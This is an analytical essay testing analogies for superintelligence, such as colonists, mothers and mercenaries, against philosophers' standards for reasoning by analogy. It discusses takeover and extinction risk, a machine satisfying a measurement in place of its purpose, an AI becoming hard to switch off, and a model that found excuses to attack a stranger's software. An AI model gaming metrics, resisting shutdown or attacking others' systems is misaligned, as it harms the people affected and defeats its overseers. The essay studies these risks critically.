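Forecasts of extinction rest on judgement, and people form much of that judgement by comparing superintelligence with things they already know. The table below compares eight of these analogies and adds a row for superintelligence. Each answer simplifies a varied history.

| Weaker party, stronger party | Did the weaker make the stronger? | Did the stronger want the weaker's land or labour? | Could they communicate? | Could the weaker acquire the stronger's abilities? | Did the stronger care about the weaker? |
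|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs and Incas, Spaniards | No | Both | Yes, through interpreters | Some, but too late | A few priests and officials did |
| Colonised peoples, colonists | No | Usually land, often labour | Yes | Often, given time | Seldom enough to give up what they wanted |
| Animals, people | No | Often both | Barely | No | About pets and some wild species |
| Working horses, farmers | No | Labour, then the land that grew their feed | Simple commands | No | Some farmers did |
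| Ants, people | No | Hardly ever | No | No | No |
| Baby, mother | No | No | By crying, later by speech | Yes, by growing up | Usually |
| Genes, people (natural selection) | Yes, blindly | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Dogs, breeders | No, breeders shaped the dogs | Labour and company | Commands and gestures | No | Often |
| People, superintelligence | Yes, on purpose | Possibly land, and labour for a while | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |

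No other row matches the last one. Among those rows, only genes made the party that outgrew them, and genes can't plan, so they couldn't test an early human brain and correct it. Moravec's "mind children" analogy comes closer, because parents make children on purpose and can talk to them. But evolution supplies most of a child's feelings, whereas the builders of a machine have to supply its feelings somehow.

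The size of the gap in ability explains little about how the weaker party fares. A newborn is far more helpless beside its mother than an Aztec was beside a Spaniard, yet the newborn usually does better. The weaker party tended to do well where the stronger one cared about it, and badly where the stronger one didn't care but wanted something it had. Where the stronger party neither cared nor wanted anything, it mostly ignored the weaker one, though it could still do harm incidentally, as people do to ants when they build a road. Optimists and pessimists can both accept this pattern, because it leaves open what a superintelligence would want.

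In every row except the last, the stronger party is human, so the comparisons are mostly evidence about one species rather than eight separate pieces of evidence about how powerful minds behave. Humans have treated weaker beings in widely different ways.

### How philosophers judge an argument by analogy

An analogy's strength can't be measured by counting similarities for it and differences against it, though textbooks often advise this. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, by the philosopher Paul Bartha, borrows an example that shows why. Two swans can be the same colour, and two line segments can be the same length. These relations have the same logical form, because in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that lines of the same length do too, because the shared form has nothing to do with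 why swans flock.

Even a close match between two cases can mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But early Mars is the better candidate for life, because cold makes life harder.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter requirements in 1966:

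- The two cases must share observable features.
- In the known case, those features must be causally tied to the further feature that the argument carries over.
- Nobody must have shown that an essential part of that causal story is missing from the new case.

Physicists once worked out how heat spreads by comparing it to a flowing fluid. They later learned that heat, unlike the fluid, isn't conserved, which made the analogy unacceptable under Hesse's third requirement.

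Bartha thinks Hesse was on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as colour and crackle, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by points. Bartha therefore asks for a clear connection in the known case, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical. There must also be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. Franklin proposed an experiment to test his guess, but a similar test is harder to arrange for a superintelligence.

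Bartha also notes that people who call a conclusion plausible may mean that it is fairly probable, or only that it deserves investigation. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis. John Stuart Mill apparently rejected this argument because people knew so little about the other planets. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid claimed so little. Arguments about superintelligence divide people in much the same way. In his review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran points out that people typically use analogies when they don't yet understand a subject well enough to make stronger arguments.

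### Colonists and mothers put to the test

Many pessimists argue that humanity would suffer as colonised peoples did. Leaving aside disease, which machines don't carry, three things together caused that suffering: the colonists could take what they wanted, they wanted things the inhabitants needed, and too few of them cared enough to stop. Zheng He's fleets could have taken land but had little desire for it, and the ports they visited mostly survived.

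A superintelligence would probably have the ability, at least in time. Whether it would want the resources people need is the disputed part of instrumental convergence, and whether it would care about people depends on training that nobody has done yet. So two of the three causes belong to what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the neutral analogy, the features of the known case that may or may not be present in the new one.

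The obvious difference from the analogies is that people build the machine. This would be critical if building it let them decide its goals, but present methods give developers only some influence over those goals, with no guarantee. The argument therefore makes the outcome plausible enough to justify investigation and precautions, but it can't establish how probable that outcome is.

Hinton's analogy of a mother and baby is a poor prediction of how machines will behave, but it is more useful as a description of what to build. A mother cares for her baby because of hormones and a long history of natural selection, and machines have neither. The similarity people notice is that one party is far more capable and the other is at its mercy, but this doesn't explain her care, since a burglar is also far more capable than a baby. An argument that machines will care because mothers do would therefore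 fail Hesse's third requirement.

Hinton expects machines to care about people only if somebody builds them to. His argument requires only that when the stronger party cares deeply, the weaker one can be safe without being able to enforce anything. The care causes the safety, and that effect doesn't obviously depend on hormones. The comparison gives some support to the claim that care would protect people, but none to the claim that engineers can produce it.

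### Choosing the examples

An argument can pass these tests and still mislead if its author chose the known cases because of how they ended. A catalogue published in January 2026 pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with precedents in which a similar pattern did serious harm. For example, it compares a machine that satisfies a measurement instead of the purpose behind it with the Chinese suppliers who added melamine to watered-down milk so that it would pass a protein test.

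The catalogue's stated aim is to show that such failures recur, and bad cases are enough to show that. But it ends with the claim that history has shown people in our position to be fatally exposed. A list of disasters can't support this claim, which is about how often things go wrong.

The section on hired soldiers illustrates the problem. It describes nine armed forces that turned on their employers, plus Microsoft, which outgrew IBM. The nine include the Praetorian Guard, who auctioned the Roman throne, and the Wagner Group, which sent a column towards Moscow in 2023. The section leaves out the Pope's Swiss Guard, most of whom died defending Clement VII in 1527, and the Gurkhas, who have fought for Britain since 1815. The risk of hiring an army depends on how many were hired in total, since nine betrayals in a dozen would make it reckless, while nine in a thousand would be a risk many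 rulers could sensibly take.

How an analogy ends also depends on when its story stops. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave soldiers, served well for generations before they killed a sultan. The catalogue cites the users attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o, who protested until the company brought it back, as a sign that a machine people depend on could be hard to switch off. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month.

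The catalogue's author acknowledges extensive help from AI. The same AI could presumably have written thirteen lists of good outcomes, so the length of such a list is even weaker evidence than it used to be.

To build a fair sample, researchers would need to fix a selection rule before looking at any outcomes. They might include every foreign force of more than a thousand men that a European ruler hired between 1400 and 1800. They would also need to define a bad ending and the period in which it had to occur, search hard for uneventful cases, since a quiet garrison leaves fewer records than a mutiny, and avoid treating closely linked cases as independent. Recording features like those in the table would help them find out what distinguished loyal forces from disloyal ones.

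Even a perfect sample would mostly describe human beings. It also couldn't include a case in which humanity died out, because nobody would have been left to record it.

### The dispute over method

Some people think the more basic problem is comparing superintelligence with anything at all. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They disagreed about whether a small team, or a single machine, could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world.

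Hanson offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a precedent. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to help them build better tools, a loop rather like Good's. In 1968 they demonstrated the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people understood so early what computers would be used for, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one brilliant group.

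Yudkowsky had objected to reasoning from surface similarities. Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, on Overcoming Bias, that every comparison keeps some details and drops others, and should be judged by whether it keeps the right ones for its purpose. For example, a hammer's weight and volume matter when deciding how hard it is to carry around, but its colour and texture matter when deciding whether it would look good on a wall. Hanson took his own abstractions from research on economic growth. He treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as earlier singularities because growth suddenly sped up each time.

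In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked where such groupings come from. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because you know that it disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. The second method can cover a case that nobody has seen. Yudkowsky thought that using one word, "singularity", for both farming and self-improving AI nearly assumed the conclusion. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the abstractions he was using.

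Yudkowsky asked for roughly what Hesse asked for, and he is right that a shared label proves nothing. But the biochemist in his example has studied many molecules, while nobody has studied a superintelligence. A causal story about something that doesn't exist yet is easy to get wrong, and there are no past cases to check it against.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* deals with how different a new case can be before past cases no longer help predict it. One character says that after watching many people sleep, you can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours, but you should be less sure about a cat. Another asks whether every software manager will now claim that his project is as unlike other projects as a cat is unlike a human. The first replies that such managers are fools, which is no doubt true but doesn't help anyone decide whether superintelligence differs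 from past cases as much as a cat differs from a human, or only as much as one software project differs from another.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI are largely about history. They ask why experts disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society at all, rather than whether it would help or harm people. Their best example is the quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth where Modis sees the steep middle of an S-curve that will level off. The two curves look alike until the levelling begins, so past data can't easily show who is right. S-curve forecasts can also be wrong, as when Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would stabilise at about 72 percent, but in the United States it later passed 90 percent.

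Fisher and Severini think questions like this are beyond scientific proof. That seems too strong for the pace of progress, which researchers can measure as it happens, as METR has at Anthropic, but it is more convincing for the two futures. People choose an analogy that fits their view of history, which they did not get from studying machines. Those who see history mainly as the strong dispossessing the weak will think of Cortés, while those who see it as a slow widening of sympathy will think of the laws against cruelty to animals. Fisher and Severini also warn that believing advanced AI is inevitable can make it so, because companies and states that believe this race to be first.

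Analogies can also influence governments. The Rockefeller Foundation says Lyndon Johnson's administration argued in 1965 about which earlier crisis Vietnam resembled. The Munich analogy implied that giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war. Korea could be read as a success to repeat or as a warning that China might intervene.

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including electricity, nuclear weapons, parrots, slaves and demons. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and these comparisons have very different implications for whether the weapons are legal. But metaphors have a limited effect. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than those who read about it as a "virus", but most people favoured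 such policies either way.

Maas suggests that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable when a court is choosing which body of law should cover a new machine. It doesn't work for the claim that a superintelligence will treat people as people treat chickens, because that is a prediction and will turn out true or false.

### Human drives, old prophecies and other people's histories

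A common complaint is that these comparisons credit machines with human drives. Cortés wanted gold and a pardon, and mothers want their babies to live, for reasons that go back to evolution, a history that programs don't share. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) points to an article by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight ways people humanise AI and explains how writers can avoid them.

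Careful wording prevents some confusion, but it doesn't settle what machines will do. "The machine wants land" can be reworded as "the machine's actions tend to bring land under its control", but the people living there would be no better off. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on machines having human drives, and not all pessimists assume that power brings a taste for domination. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly, depending on its values. The complaint is strongest against people who expect a superintelligence to be greedy, jealous or grateful because a person in its place would be.

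Human comparisons may fit language models better than they would fit a mind designed from scratch, because language models learn from human writing. Mythos 5, for example, behaved much as a person might when it found one excuse after another for attacking a stranger's software. Further training could reduce the likeness.

Another criticism is that both futures repeat religious hopes and fears. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci calls the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his argument that the two writers borrowed the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Both writers separate mind from body as they separate software from hardware. They feel held back by slow, mortal flesh and look forward to a glorious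 new world that people will enter by copying their minds into machines. They expect technology to create an earthly paradise before biological life gives way to machines. This resembles the order of events in Revelation, where Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears.

The resemblance to religion is hard to deny. Fisher and Severini report that when Kurzweil was asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered "Not yet." But a forecast can resemble scripture and still be true. Fear of nuclear war also resembles the Book of Revelation, but the weapons are real. The resemblance is a reason to check the evidence carefully, since people may ask for less of it when an idea promises something people have long hoped for. This applies most clearly to optimists like Kurzweil. Pessimists also have prophets and dates, but their usual story has no judgement or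 salvation, and humanity dies as a side effect of something else.

Geraci and Robinson's symposium grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, on land that a small sect, the Panacea Society, believed was the Garden of Eden. The sect's last member died in 2012 after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, by contrast, changed their predicted dates in response to a measurement.

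In an essay in the symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism. A related objection applies to the analogies. A writer who uses the Tasmanians to warn prosperous readers about computers turns the Tasmanians' history into a parable about other people, and tends to leave out the survivors, as Wells did in his novel.

Wells's comparison can be defended because he aimed it at the colonisers' own countrymen. It is much harder to defend when people use it to compare intelligence instead of technology, as if Europeans had surpassed Tasmanians the way a superintelligence would surpass everyone. Colonists used a similar claim to excuse what they did. The argument is also bad by Hesse's standard, because it depends on a difference in intelligence that didn't exist between Europeans and Tasmanians.
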